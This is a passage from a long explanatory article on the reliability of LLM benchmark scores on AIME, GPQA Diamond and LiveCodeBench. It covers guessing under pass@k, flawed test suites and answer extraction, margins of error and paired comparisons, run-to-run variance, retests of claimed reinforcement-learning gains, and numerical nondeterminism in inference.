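| 1,024 | 64.1% | not reported | over 99.9% |

On GPQA Diamond, pass@16 is practically useless, since a program that picks letters at random scores 99%. On AIME, guessing matters little up to 64 attempts, so it can't account for much of R1's pass@64 of 90.0% on AIME 2024. It matters more after that. Between 64 and 256 attempts, the 7B model's score rose by 8.1 points. If the model had guessed blindly at every problem still unsolved after 64 attempts, its score would have risen by about 11 points. Models don't guess evenly, and they often repeat the same wrong answer, but it's impossible to tell from the scores alone whether the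 later successes came from skill or luck.

Researchers disagree about what pass@k measures. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning, the reward-based training that produced R1. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training mostly makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning, similarly treats pass@1 as a measure of reliability and pass@k as a measure of capability.

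Dragoi, Pintilie and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Pass@k* that pass@k partly measures luck when k is very large. In one of their mathematics tests, there were only 30 different answers, and a model without the extra training reached a pass@k of 100% after 8,192 attempts. By the formula, any model with some chance of giving the right answer will eventually produce it.

Yue and colleagues anticipated this objection. They read the working for the AIME 2024 problems the models solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The original model gave at least one correct answer with sound reasoning on five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model did so on four of six. They found the same pattern on programming problems, where it is nearly impossible to pass every test by guessing. So luck probably isn't the whole explanation, although six problems is a very small sample.

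Requiring a minimum success rate is a better way to limit the effect of luck. Dragoi and colleagues propose Cover@τ, the share of problems that a model gets right in at least a proportion τ of its attempts. If one model solves each problem in half of its attempts, and another always solves half of the problems and never solves the rest, both have a pass@1 of 50%. With τ set to 80%, the first model scores 0% and the second scores 50%.

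On one set of unfamiliar mathematics problems, the untrained model solved 14.9% at a threshold of 20% correct attempts, but only 1.1% at a threshold of 80%. A common type of reinforcement learning made the model more reliable, raising these figures to 22.7% and 12.0%. With enough attempts, a threshold of 50% would also reduce the score from blind guessing on GPQA Diamond to almost zero.

### How a wrong program passes

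Unlike the other two benchmarks, LiveCodeBench has no guessing baseline, because a program has to produce the right output for every test input. Its weakness is that the tests cover only a few of the possible inputs. Jain and colleagues provided an average of 17 tests per problem in the original version. They used AtCoder's official tests, which were public at the time. LeetCode kept its tests private, so they had GPT-4-Turbo write small programs that produce random inputs within a problem's limits, and used a known correct solution to get the right outputs.

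The tests have since become harder to obtain. AtCoder stopped publishing them for new contests in December 2024, according to *Rethinking Verification for LLM Code Generation* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The maintainers of LiveCodeBench released a "lite" version with fewer tests to make it run faster. Researchers still use it, for example in *Agents that Matter* (2026), which allows a program six seconds per test.

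Random tests can miss faults in a program, as the invented problem about shop takings shows. The task is to find the smallest number of consecutive days whose takings add up to at least a target T. A program might give a nonsensical answer when the total for all the days is below T, but no test will reveal this if the generator always picks small targets. Another program might slowly check every stretch of days. With 1,000 days there are only about 500,000 stretches, so this program passes unless a test comes close to the maximum of 200,000 days.

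*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes a LeetCode problem in LiveCodeBench where one program passed even though it was slow enough to have exceeded LeetCode's time limit. A faster program failed because it used an add-on library that the marking software didn't have.

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022), on an earlier system for contest programming, calls wrong programs that pass "false positives" and slow ones "slow positives". Its team reduced the false-positive rate of its own problem collection from 62% to 4% by adding tests and removing poorly tested problems. Estimates for LiveCodeBench vary widely:

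- Ma and colleagues took model-written programs that had passed LiveCodeBench's tests and submitted them to LeetCode. LeetCode found errors in 20% of those for medium problems and 40% of those for hard ones.
- *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) did the same with 216 programs that models had repaired, and LeetCode rejected four, or 1.85%. It also cites a rate of 6.5% for newly written programs, based on 101 examples.

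The repaired programs started out almost correct, with at most a few deliberate bugs, so they had less room for hidden mistakes, which probably explains much of the difference. If the 40% figure held for a model that scored 50% on hard LeetCode problems, its true score would be 30%. But the figure shouldn't be applied to all of LiveCodeBench, since the older AtCoder problems have official tests.

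Adding more random tests helps less than one might expect, because they tend to catch the same mistakes. Ma and colleagues approximate this by treating n similar tests as a smaller number of independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the average correlation between tests. Suppose each test has a 10% chance of exposing a certain mistake. Seventeen independent tests would catch it 83% of the time. With a correlation of 0.1, they are worth only about 6.5 independent tests and catch it about half of the time. Even an unlimited number would be worth only ten independent tests and catch it 65% of the time.

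In *How Many Code and Test Cases Are Enough?* (2025), tests made by LiveCodeBench's method caught nearly all the wrong programs in an unfiltered collection, but just over half in a smaller set that the researchers chose to represent different kinds of failure. Most wrong programs are easy to catch, so a high overall detection rate can hide serious gaps. In *OJBench* (2025), a harder programming benchmark, every model's score fell as the number of tests increased.

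Official contest tests also let some faulty programs through. In *Beyond the Verdict* (2026), an AI system that looks for errors in programs found inputs that broke two solutions with full marks in USACO, the US computing olympiad. One solution gave a wrong answer on a test the system created. The other ran too slowly when all 200,000 cows in the problem followed the same strategy, a case the official tests had evidently missed.

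### How a correct program fails

Marking software can also reject correct programs. *AetherCode* (2025), another contest benchmark, therefore rates a set of tests by the share of correct programs that pass and the share of incorrect programs that fail. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) found that the tests for 35 of 122 problems in CodeContests, the AlphaCode team's collection, rejected some correct programs.

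Gao, Khosrowshahi and colleagues (2026), in *GVS5H*, found two such faults in LiveCodeBench while testing models on its 100 most recent hard problems. The first was that when a program used a common way of reading input one line at a time, the marking software returned the first line every time, so the program never received the rest. Of the programs that read input this way, 86% failed, compared with 18% of the others.

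The other fault was in the answer keys. Jain and colleagues had meant to exclude problems with several correct answers, but four of these 100 problems had more than one. The software accepted only the stored answer. This is how fixing the two faults changed the scores:

| Model | Original score | Change from fixing how programs run | Change from fixing answer keys | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
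| Claude Fable 5 | 87.4% | 0.0 | +3.0 | 90.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 84.2% | +1.2 | +3.0 | 88.4% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 78.8% | +2.4 | +3.0 | 84.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 69.8% | +8.4 | +2.6 | 80.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 60.4% | +8.0 | +2.0 | 70.4% |

The answer keys affected all five models about equally. The input fault lowered the two GPT models' scores by about eight points each but didn't affect Claude Fable 5, which never read input in the affected way. After correction, the gap between Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra shrank from 17.6 points to 9.6, so nearly half of Fable 5's apparent lead came from marking errors. Gao and colleagues rechecked only programs that had failed, so the corrected scores may still include wrong programs that passed.

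### Finding the answer in the text

The software has to find an answer before marking it. A model may run out of tokens, fail to box its answer or write it in unexpected notation. In the same LiveCodeBench experiment, Qwen3.8-27B reached the limit of 128,000 tokens in 150 of 500 runs, but only 35 runs contained no program. Many of the interrupted runs had a complete solution earlier in the text, which the software found because it also searched the unfinished reasoning. Software that searched only the final answer would have given those runs no credit.

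Different notation for the same answer causes similar problems. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* removes formatting commands and extra spaces, then requires an exact text match. A method like this can treat 1/2 and 0.5 as different answers. AIME answers are less of a problem because they are whole numbers, but a plain text comparison would still reject "073" when the stored answer is "73".

Misreading a model's correct answer to one problem in every attempt lowers its score on a 30-problem test by 3.3 points. Balunovic and colleagues therefore wrote a parser that converts answers into mathematical expressions and checks whether they equal the correct ones, however the model wrote them. They also use Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, to check whether each answer means the same as the correct one. If the two checks give different results, a person reviews the response and corrects the parser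 if necessary.

People also check answers that the parser couldn't read and cases where the correct answer appears in the working but the software didn't extract it. They check unusually short outputs too, since the company running the model may have cut them off. If this happens often, the team may run the model again through another company.

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models, describes a similar combination on its methods page, *Intelligence Benchmarking*. The company uses text patterns to find the letter in a multiple-choice answer and a language model to check whether mathematical answers are equal.

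Using a model as a judge is fairly safe if it has the correct answer to compare with. Chandak and colleagues found that on GPQA Diamond, even small recent models given the reference answer agreed with human markers nearly as well as the markers agreed with each other. Models without the reference answer did worse, and over 80% of the two strongest judges' errors were accepting wrong answers. The experiment didn't cover deliberate attempts to fool the judge, such as giving a vague answer or several answers at once.

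## What statistics says about scores on 30 or 198 questions

Even with perfect marking, a score on these tests depends partly on chance, because the tests have so few questions. Each of the 30 AIME problems in a year is worth 3.3 percentage points, and each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond is worth about half a point. LiveCodeBench is much larger, with 1,055 problems from May 2023 to April 2025 in its sixth release, according to *USA* (2026), a paper on training language agents. But testers want problems that are newer than a model's training data, so they usually use only the recent ones. For example, *No Task Vector Is an Island* (Zhou, Han and colleagues, 2026), a study of merging models, used sets of 167 and 175 problems.

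These sets have names like "v5" and "v6", which mean different things in different papers. *PromptCoT 2.0* (2025), on generating practice problems for models, uses the same two names for sets of other sizes:

| Paper | Problems called "v5" | Problems called "v6" |
|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | 167, October 2024 to January 2025 | 175, February to April 2025 |
| *PromptCoT 2.0* | 279, August 2024 to February 2025 | 131, February to May 2025 |
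| *USA* | not used | 1,055, May 2023 to April 2025 |

Scores depend on the dates of the problems. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025), the paper on a seven-billion-parameter reasoning model from Nvidia, lists eleven models' scores on problems from both before and after 1 February 2025. All eleven did worse on the newer problems, by 0.4 to 8.5 points. The newer problems may have been harder, or some models may have seen the older ones in training.

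Another way to deal with a small test is to combine several years of it. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?*, used the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025 to make their results less variable. Older problems are more likely to be in a model's training data, but this matters less in a study like theirs, which compares compressed models with their originals, because both versions had the same training data.

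### Where the error comes from

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions on a test as a random sample from a huge imaginary pool of similar questions. A model's true score is its average over the whole pool, and its score on the test is an estimate of that average.

The estimate can be wrong for two reasons. The test may happen to contain questions that suit the model, and the model may happen to do well or badly on its attempts. Suppose a model has a chance pᵢ of solving question i. If it makes n separate attempts, its average on that question varies around pᵢ with a variance of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/n. (Variance is the average squared distance from the mean.) The chances pᵢ also vary from one question to another, which adds Var(pᵢ). Averaging over N independent questions divides the total by N:

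variance of the score = [Var(pᵢ) + mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/n] / N.

The square root of this variance is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured score and the true one. Adding questions reduces the whole variance, but adding attempts reduces only the part divided by n.

For example, suppose a model always solves 20 of 30 questions, solves 5 half of the time and never solves the other 5. Its average score is (20 + 2.5)/30 = 75%. Var(pᵢ) is the mean of the squared chances minus the square of the mean, or 21.25/30 − 0.75² = 0.1458. Only the five uncertain questions contribute to the other part of the variance, which is 5 × 0.25/30 = 0.0417. With one attempt per question, the standard error is √[(0.1458 + 0.0417)/30], or 7.9 points. With 64 attempts per question, it is still 7.0 points.

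Four attempts would have brought it down to 7.2, so the other 60 lower it very little. How much repetition helps depends on how many questions the model sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong. In an example of Miller's, where the model's chances of answering each question correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1, two attempts reduce the variance by a third, four reduce it by half, and unlimited attempts reduce it by two thirds.

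With one attempt per question, the formula reduces to s(1 − s)/N, where s is the average score. People usually report a 95% margin, which is 1.96 standard errors on either side of the score. This table gives the margins for tests of different sizes, with one attempt per question:

| Test | Questions | Margin at a score of 50% | Margin at a score of 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME, one year | 30 | ± 17.9 points | ± 10.7 points |
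| AIME, four years | 120 | ± 8.9 | ± 5.4 |
| LiveCodeBench, smaller recent set | 167 | ± 7.6 | ± 4.6 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | ± 7.0 | ± 4.2 |
| LiveCodeBench, whole sixth release | 1,055 | ± 3.0 | ± 1.8 |

A score of 90% on a single year's AIME is compatible with a true score of about 80%. If the model always solves the same 27 problems and always fails the other three, repeated attempts at them will not narrow this margin.

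Miller advises against lowering the temperature as a way to make scores steadier with less computation. Suppose a model's chances of answering true-or-false questions correctly are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero it always gives its more likely answer, so each chance becomes either 0 or 1. This removes the randomness in the answers, but it triples the variance of these chances, Var(pᵢ), from 1/12 to 1/4, and extra attempts can no longer reduce the error. The average score can also change, as in another of Miller's examples, where it rises from 67% to 75%.

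Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found a similar trade-off on CRUXEval, a test of predicting what programs do. Most of the error came from the model's varying answers at a temperature of 0.8 and from the choice of questions at 0.2, but the total error was about the same.

### These questions, or questions like them

A margin of error means little unless it is clear what the score is meant to estimate. If the aim is to estimate how well a model does on these particular 30 problems, the only uncertainty comes from the randomness of its attempts. If the aim is to estimate how well it would do on other problems of the same kind, the choice of problems adds uncertainty too. Wang compares the first aim to a driving theory test whose questions are all public, where a learner needs to know exactly those answers. People who quote an AIME score usually have the second aim, since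 the 2025 AIME problems have already been solved.

Many published error figures cover only the randomness of the attempts. In the AceReason paper, Liu and colleagues report standard deviations on AIME 2024 of 1.8 points when they average 16 attempts, 1.2 points for 32 and 0.7 points for 64. They used the same 30 questions every time, so Var(pᵢ) does not contribute to the error, which by the formula should shrink in proportion to 1/√n. Starting from 1.8, that gives about 1.3 for 32 attempts and 0.9 for 64, so the reported figures fall slightly faster than the formula predicts.

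The difference may only mean that the standard deviations are imprecise. Running the whole test a few times and measuring how much the total varies gives a poor estimate of the standard deviation. In a simulation of five runs on 100 questions, Wang found that an estimate made this way had about 500 times the variance of one made from the results on each question.

Even with a standard deviation of 0.7, the score could change by several points on next year's exam. AceReason-Nemotron-1.1-7B scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, so its total variance per question with one attempt is 0.726 × 0.274, or about 0.20. If the reported standard deviations are typical of this model, variation between its attempts at the same question accounts for 0.09 to 0.16 of that. The rest comes from differences between questions, which produce a standard error of roughly 4 to 6 points on a 30-question exam.

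The 0.7 figure is still useful for judging results on the same questions. Liu and colleagues compared two ways of handling answers that exceeded the length limit in the last stage of training. The resulting models scored 70.2% and 71.4% on AIME 2024. If each score has a standard deviation of 0.7, their difference has a standard deviation of 0.7 × √2, or about 1.0, and a 95% margin of about 1.9 points. The 1.2-point gap could therefore be chance. The method that scored higher also did better on AIME 2025 and on both sets of LiveCodeBench problems, which makes the overall result more convincing.

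MathArena's margins need similar care. Balunovic and colleagues tested GPT-5 on 20 problems from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that people solve by writing programs. They reported a score of 55% ± 10.9. The paper describes a calculation based on the number of questions, but 20 questions would give

1.96 × √(0.55 × 0.45/20) = 21.8 points.

The published margin matches 80 independent trials, counting four attempts at each of 20 problems. This is a reasonable and even cautious margin for GPT-5's performance on those 20 problems. For similar problems in general, it would be right only if all 20 were equally hard for the model. If GPT-5 always solved 11 of them and never solved the other nine, the correct margin would be 21.8 percentage points. The correct margin is presumably between the published figure and 21.8.

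The same applies to GPT-5's average of 91.25% ± 2.4 on MathArena's four main contests, which have 130 problems in total. That margin is consistent with 520 independent answers, four per problem. Using the number of problems as the sample size would double the margin to about 4.9.

Miller warns against treating repeated answers to one question as independent. Doing so with 64 attempts at each of 30 problems would treat the test as if it had 1,920 questions. For the model in the worked example, this would give a margin of ± 1.9 points, when the correct margin for questions of this kind is about ± 13.7.

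The formula may also exaggerate the error, because the AIME isn't a random sample of problems. Its organisers arrange each paper from easy to hard, so no year has 15 problems as hard as its final problem. If every paper had the same mix of difficulties, scores would vary less from year to year than the formula predicts. But the mix may well change, and easier papers could partly explain why students' average scores have risen since 2023. The uncertainty about scores on next year's paper is probably smaller than the formula gives, but by an unknown amount.

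### Comparing two models on the same questions

Most people use these tests to compare models, and a small test is more informative for comparisons than the margins above suggest. If two models answer the same questions, an unusually easy set raises both scores. A paired statistical test accounts for this by using the difference between the models' scores on each question.

Suppose model A solves 160 of the 198 questions on GPQA Diamond and model B solves 150, a gap of about 5 percentage points. If they had answered different sets of 198 questions, the 95% margin of error on the gap would be about 8 points, and the result would be inconclusive. But suppose they answered the same questions, and only one model was right on 20 of them, A on 15 and B on 5. If the models were equally good, which one solved each of these 20 questions would be like a coin toss. A split at least as uneven as 15 to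 5 would then happen only about 4% of the time, so A is probably better. If the models had instead differed on 60 questions, split 35 to 25, the gap in total score would be the same, but the evidence would be much weaker because a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about a quarter of the time.

In general, the variance of the difference is

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B),

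where the covariance, Cov(A, B), is large when the models find the same questions easy and the same questions hard. If the two variances are equal, the correlation between the models is 0.5 and there is no randomness in their answers, pairing halves the variance. A paired test could therefore get by with half as many questions. Miller, who uses this example, puts the reduction at a third, but that would take a correlation of only one third.

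Wang compared more than 100,000 pairs of models on a range of tests and found that, with one attempt per question, the standard error of the difference between two models' scores is usually about the same as the standard error of one model's score. Without pairing, it would be about 1.4 times as large. If this holds for AIME and GPQA Diamond, the margins in the table above are also roughly how far apart two models' scores must be for the difference to be convincing. At scores around 90%, the gap must be nearly 11 points on one year's AIME and about 4 on GPQA Diamond.

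Averaging several attempts helps more in a paired test, because pairing has already removed much of the error from the choice of questions. Wang illustrates this with HumanEval, the older programming test, which has 164 questions. For two models that score about 50%, these are the smallest gaps that would count as significant at the usual 5% level:

| Method | Smallest significant gap |
|---|---|
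| Separate comparison, one attempt | 11 points |
| Separate comparison, averaged attempts | 8 points |
| Paired comparison, one attempt | 8 points |
| Paired comparison, averaged attempts | 2 to 4 points |

The gain is greatest when the models are closely related. Wang used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software-repair tasks, to compare two training runs that started from the same model. With one attempt per task, the paired difference was 1.7 standard errors, below the usual threshold of 1.96. Averaging the results of five successive versions from each run raised it to 3.5.

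A model and its compressed copy are also closely related, so repeated attempts are probably well worth the computation for checking whether compression did damage. They help much less with estimating how good a single model is at AIME problems in general.

Balunovic and colleagues rank models with a paired permutation test, which repeatedly swaps two models' results on randomly chosen problems and counts how often the gap is as large as the real one. Across the four contests, the test places GPT-5 between first and fourth and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between twelfth and seventeenth. It could not order the top three models, which scored within one point of each other. The researchers note that contests for people are also small yet produce useful results, and that different contests rank models in similar ways. This is good support for ranking models that are far apart, but not for drawing strong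 conclusions from a gap of one or two points.

A true gap just large enough to count as significant is still easy to miss, because chance can make the measured gap smaller. Miller calculates the true gap that a paired test would detect 80% of the time. For 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, it is about 13 points with one attempt per question and 7.5 with ten. These figures assume evenly spread chances of success and a correlation of one third, since Miller again uses the smaller reduction. On the same assumptions, the gap for 30 questions is about 34 points with one attempt per question, 19 with ten and 17 with unlimited attempts. Detecting a 3-point gap would take 969 questions if the answers had no randomness, and more if they did. Miller concludes that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions.

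Wang accepts that difficulty can make up for a small sample in extreme cases. If a model solved a famous open problem, that one success would be strong evidence of ability, because the model would be unlikely to solve it by luck. But on a test where models already solve a fair share of the problems, one more success isn't surprising enough to prove much. Interviewers learn a lot from a few hard problems because they pay attention to how the candidate solves them, whereas an automatic marker records only right or wrong, even after 15,000 tokens of working.

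Paired tests also require each model's result on every question, but many leaderboards publish only totals. A reader with only two totals has to use the wider margins of error that come from treating the scores as independent, or rely on a rule of thumb like Wang's.

### A dispute about very small tests

Margins of 1.96 standard errors rest on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results follows a bell-shaped normal distribution, almost regardless of what the individual results look like. Researchers disagree about how many results are enough. Miller recommends these margins for tests with many questions and uses them for HumanEval, which has 164. Wang considers them adequate above 100 questions.

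Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that confidence intervals based on the central limit theorem are unreliable for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. They simulated tests for which they knew the model's true score and checked how often the intervals contained it. With 100 questions, the 95% intervals contained the true score 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions they contained it less often.

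The method fails most obviously near the top of the scale, where the best models now score. If a model solves all 30 AIME problems in one attempt, s(1 − s) is zero, so the margin is also zero, which would imply that the model's true score is certainly 100%. If it solves 27, the interval runs from 79.3% to an impossible 100.7%.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval, a formula from 1927, or a simple Bayesian interval. The Bayesian method starts by treating every true score from 0 to 100% as equally likely and then updates this with the results. These are the intervals for a few AIME and GPQA Diamond scores:

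| Result | Usual interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 27 of 30 | 79.3% to 100.7% | 74.4% to 96.5% |
| 30 of 30 | 100% to 100% | 88.6% to 100% |
| 178 of 198 | 85.7% to 94.1% | 84.9% to 93.4% |

The Bayesian interval for a perfect AIME score is 88.8% to 99.9%, almost the same as Wilson's. The dispute hardly matters on GPQA Diamond, where the choice of method changes each end of the interval by less than a percentage point, but it clearly matters on a single AIME, and Bowyer and colleagues have the better case. Their alternatives take one or two lines of code and work just as well on large tests, so there is little reason to keep a method whose intervals can extend above 100%.

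The Wilson interval assumes a single right-or-wrong result for each question. Applying it to all 1,920 answers from a run with 64 attempts at each question would be wrong, for the reason Miller gives. Bowyer and colleagues propose a more elaborate Bayesian method for grouped results, which could treat the attempts at each question as a group.

### When the questions are related

All of these calculations assume that the questions are independent. If several questions have a common source, a model that can solve one can probably solve the others, so each adds less information. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect on GSM-Symbolic, a set of grade-school problems made by changing the details in templates. The score on 100 problems from 100 different templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 points. With ten problems from each of ten templates, it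 was 9.2 points. The usual 95% intervals stayed about the same width, so they contained the right value only 51% of the time.

The standard correction multiplies the error by

√(1 + (V − 1)ρ),

where V is the number of questions from each source and ρ is the correlation between them. It is the same adjustment that Ma and colleagues make for similar program tests. Qiu estimated ρ at 0.74 for the templates, so ten problems from each increase the error by a factor of about 2.8. By this measure, 100 problems are worth only about 13 independent ones.

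The three tests are not built from templates, so the effect should be much smaller. GPQA Diamond can still contain several questions by the same writer, and LiveCodeBench several problems from the same contest. SWE-bench Verified, whose 500 tasks come from 12 software projects, may be a closer comparison. Qiu found that which project a task came from accounted for only about 3% of the variation in results. If the questions on GPQA Diamond came in groups of five, with a correlation of 0.03 within each group, its margin of error would be only about 6% wider.

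The correction matters far more for researchers who try to enlarge the AIME by changing the numbers or wording of its problems. Ten versions of each of 30 problems make 300 questions, but if the versions of a problem were as closely related as those made from a single GSM-Symbolic template, the 300 would measure a model's accuracy only about as precisely as 39 independent questions.

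## What changes when the same model is tested again

The formulas in the previous section predict how much a score should vary from one run to the next. Several groups have measured the variation directly by giving a model the same questions many times. Zhu and colleagues took four of the small models that DeepSeek released with R1 and ran each of them 64 times:

| Model size (parameters) | AIME 2024, lowest to highest | AIME 2024, average | GPQA Diamond, lowest to highest | GPQA Diamond, average |
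|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.0% to 43.3% | 31.2% | 34.3% to 48.0% | 40.3% |
| 7 billion | 36.7% to 70.0% | 54.4% | 47.0% to 63.6% | 54.7% |
| 14 billion | 56.7% to 80.0% | 69.2% | 55.6% to 65.2% | 61.3% |
| 32 billion | 60.0% to 83.3% | 71.8% | 61.1% to 75.8% | 67.4% |

Most runs were closer to the average than these extremes. The 14B model solved 20, 21 or 22 problems in 43 of its 64 runs on AIME 2024, and the standard deviation of its scores works out to 5.2 points. Still, the 7B model's best run beat the 14B model's average, so anyone who saw only that run would have badly overrated the 7B model.

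Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models of 1.5 or 7 billion parameters with 20 different seeds and reported a standard deviation between seeds of 5 to 15 points in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*. A standard deviation of 15 points can't be right for AIME. Even if a model had a 50% chance of solving each of the 30 problems, the standard deviation would be √(0.25/30), or 9.1 points. The 15 points are probably the gap between a model's best and worst runs. In the paper's main results, most standard deviations on AIME 2024 are between 3 and 7 points, and the largest is 8.9.

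Larger models vary too. In 50 runs on AIME 2025, the 70-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek released alongside R1 scored from 30% to 70%. OpenAI's o3-mini scored from 70% to 100%. Even averages of five runs could differ by 5 to 10 points for the same model.

Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend at least ten runs on a test as small as AIME. With a standard deviation of 5.2 points per run, an average of ten has a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, so it can still be 3 points off.

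Repeating a run helps only if the random choices differ each time. Zhu and colleagues also tried 16 repeats with the same seed. In 37 of 48 such tests of the 1.5B model, the result never changed after the first run, and in the other 11 it settled after the second. Each average of 16 runs therefore included only one or two distinct results. On AIME 2024, this average was 18.3% with one seed and 36.7% with another. With two of the 16 seeds, the 7B model scored higher than the 14B model, although its 64-run average was about 15 points lower.

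### Changing the settings

Hochlehnert and colleagues then varied one setting at a time. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 changed a model's average score by up to 15 points. Higher temperatures generally gave better scores, but the scores varied more between runs. Changing top-p, which limits sampling to the most likely tokens, changed scores by up to 8 points, and higher values were usually better. AIME 2024 scores differed by up to 8 points for one 1.5B model and 6 points for a 7B model when each was run on five computer clusters with different hardware.

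Chance could explain a good part of the smaller figures, though it less easily explains the effect of temperature. If each score is an average of ten runs with a standard deviation of 5.5 points per run, the highest and lowest of five such scores will differ by about 4 points on average, even if the hardware makes no difference. For eleven scores, one for each value of top-p, the expected gap is about 5.5 points. The published figures are also the largest that the researchers found in several models, which makes it more likely that chance inflated them.

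Zhu and colleagues found smaller hardware effects with more runs. When they split a model's calculations across two processors instead of one, its 64-run averages changed by less than 2 points. They consider many of these changes meaningful because repeating the test on the same setup changed the averages less. But for 18 of their 20 models, the repeat gave the same AIME 2024 average to one decimal place. Independent 64-run averages would typically differ by about 0.7 points, so the repeats probably reused the same random numbers and understated how much scores vary by chance. Changes of a point or two may well be chance.

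The wording and formatting of the test also matter:

- Some collections of AIME problems include the diagrams as drawing code, and others leave them out. Zhu and colleagues found that switching between collections changed scores by up to 3.9 points, and that models mostly did better with the full diagrams. The largest of these changes are probably real.
- Putting the instruction before the question instead of after it changed the scores of the four models in the table by less than 2 points.
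- Hochlehnert and colleagues got the best results from a mathematics instruction together with the model's chat template, the fixed formatting that separates the user's text from the model's. Leaving out the template lowered scores, especially for models trained to follow instructions.
- Low token budgets also reduced scores.

Two evaluation programs can give different scores even with the same model, hardware and seeds. Hochlehnert and colleagues compared lighteval and evalchemy on AIME 2024. One model scored 26.6% with both, but S1.1-7B scored 22.2% with lighteval and 17.7% with evalchemy. Each score comes from only three runs, or 90 answers, so the gap between S1.1-7B's two scores is four answers.

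### Retesting claimed improvements

These effects matter most when someone reports that a new training method has raised a score by a few points. In early 2025, many groups took DeepSeek's 1.5B model and trained it further with reinforcement learning. Hochlehnert and colleagues retested the results on the same hardware and software, with ten runs per model on each AIME and the best settings they could find for each. DeepSeek's original model averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024 and 22.3% on AIME 2025. The table gives the gains over those scores:

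| Further-trained model | Gain on AIME 2024 | Gain on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Open-RS1 | +0.2 points | −1.0 points |
| Open-RS2 | +2.6 | +0.4 |
| Open-RS3 | +1.0 | +2.4 |
| II-Thought | +3.3 | +1.7 |
| STILL-3 | +6.0 | +1.7 |
| FastCuRL | +7.6 | +4.7 |
| DeepScaleR | +8.3 | +8.0 |

The Open-RS developers had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on AIME and two other mathematics tests, but these gains almost disappeared in the retest.

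Hochlehnert and colleagues point out that all of the improvements on AIME 2024 fall within the range of scores that the original model reached in separate runs. This is a good reason to distrust a gain based on one run, but it is too harsh a standard for their own retest, which averages ten runs and so gives much steadier scores. By the usual calculation, two of these averages need to be about 4 to 6 points apart for the difference to be convincing. On AIME 2024, the gains of STILL-3, FastCuRL and DeepScaleR are all large enough. On AIME 2025, DeepScaleR's gain clearly is and FastCuRL's only just is. Hochlehnert and colleagues, who judged the models on six tests together, credit only DeepScaleR with a robust improvement.

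Nearly all the models, including the original, did worse on AIME 2025, so a lower score alone is not a sign of overfitting (learning the particular test too closely). The gain over the original model is a better measure, because both models faced the same harder questions. The clearest cases are LIMR and Oat-Zero, which were trained with reinforcement learning from a different model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B. They gained 10.0 and 7.3 points over that model on AIME 2024, but on AIME 2025 LIMR lost 0.9 points and Oat-Zero gained 0.1.

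Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret this as overfitting to the older exam. The developers may have chosen their training settings partly by looking at AIME 2024 scores, or the starting model may have been trained on the 2024 problems and become better at reproducing them. Open Reasoner Zero, also trained with reinforcement learning, was an exception, gaining 16.4 points over its starting model on AIME 2024 and 15.7 on AIME 2025. Models trained on written solutions from stronger models also generally kept their gains on the newer exam. OpenThinker, for instance, beat its starting model by 18.2 points on the 2024 exam and 18.7 on the 2025 one.

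### How a rounding error changes an answer

A model often gives different answers to the same question even at a temperature of zero, where it always takes the most likely next token. This happens because of the way computers round numbers.

Most models run in a 16-bit format called BF16, which keeps only about two or three significant decimal digits, so rounding can make a sum depend on the order in which the numbers are added. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1. The next number BF16 can store after 1 is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. But 1 + 0.0016 rounds down to 1, and adding 0.0027 to that also rounds down to 1.

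A model adds many numbers to produce each token, and the order of addition can change with the hardware and how busy it is. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) explains how server load can change the order. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch. To work quickly, the software splits each long sum into parts, and it may split the sum differently for small and large batches. The server normally gives the same results if it receives exactly the same batch twice, but a user can't control who else is sending requests, so the same question may be computed slightly differently each time.

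A different set-up usually doesn't change which token the model picks, because one token is clearly the most likely. It matters when two are nearly tied. In one of Yuan and colleagues' examples, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. With a different set-up, "have" had 46.65% and "know" 46.64%, so the model wrote "have" instead. Every later token then depends on a slightly different text, and after a few thousand tokens the model may be using a different method and may reach a different answer.

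Thinking Machines Lab asked a model with 235 billion parameters to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

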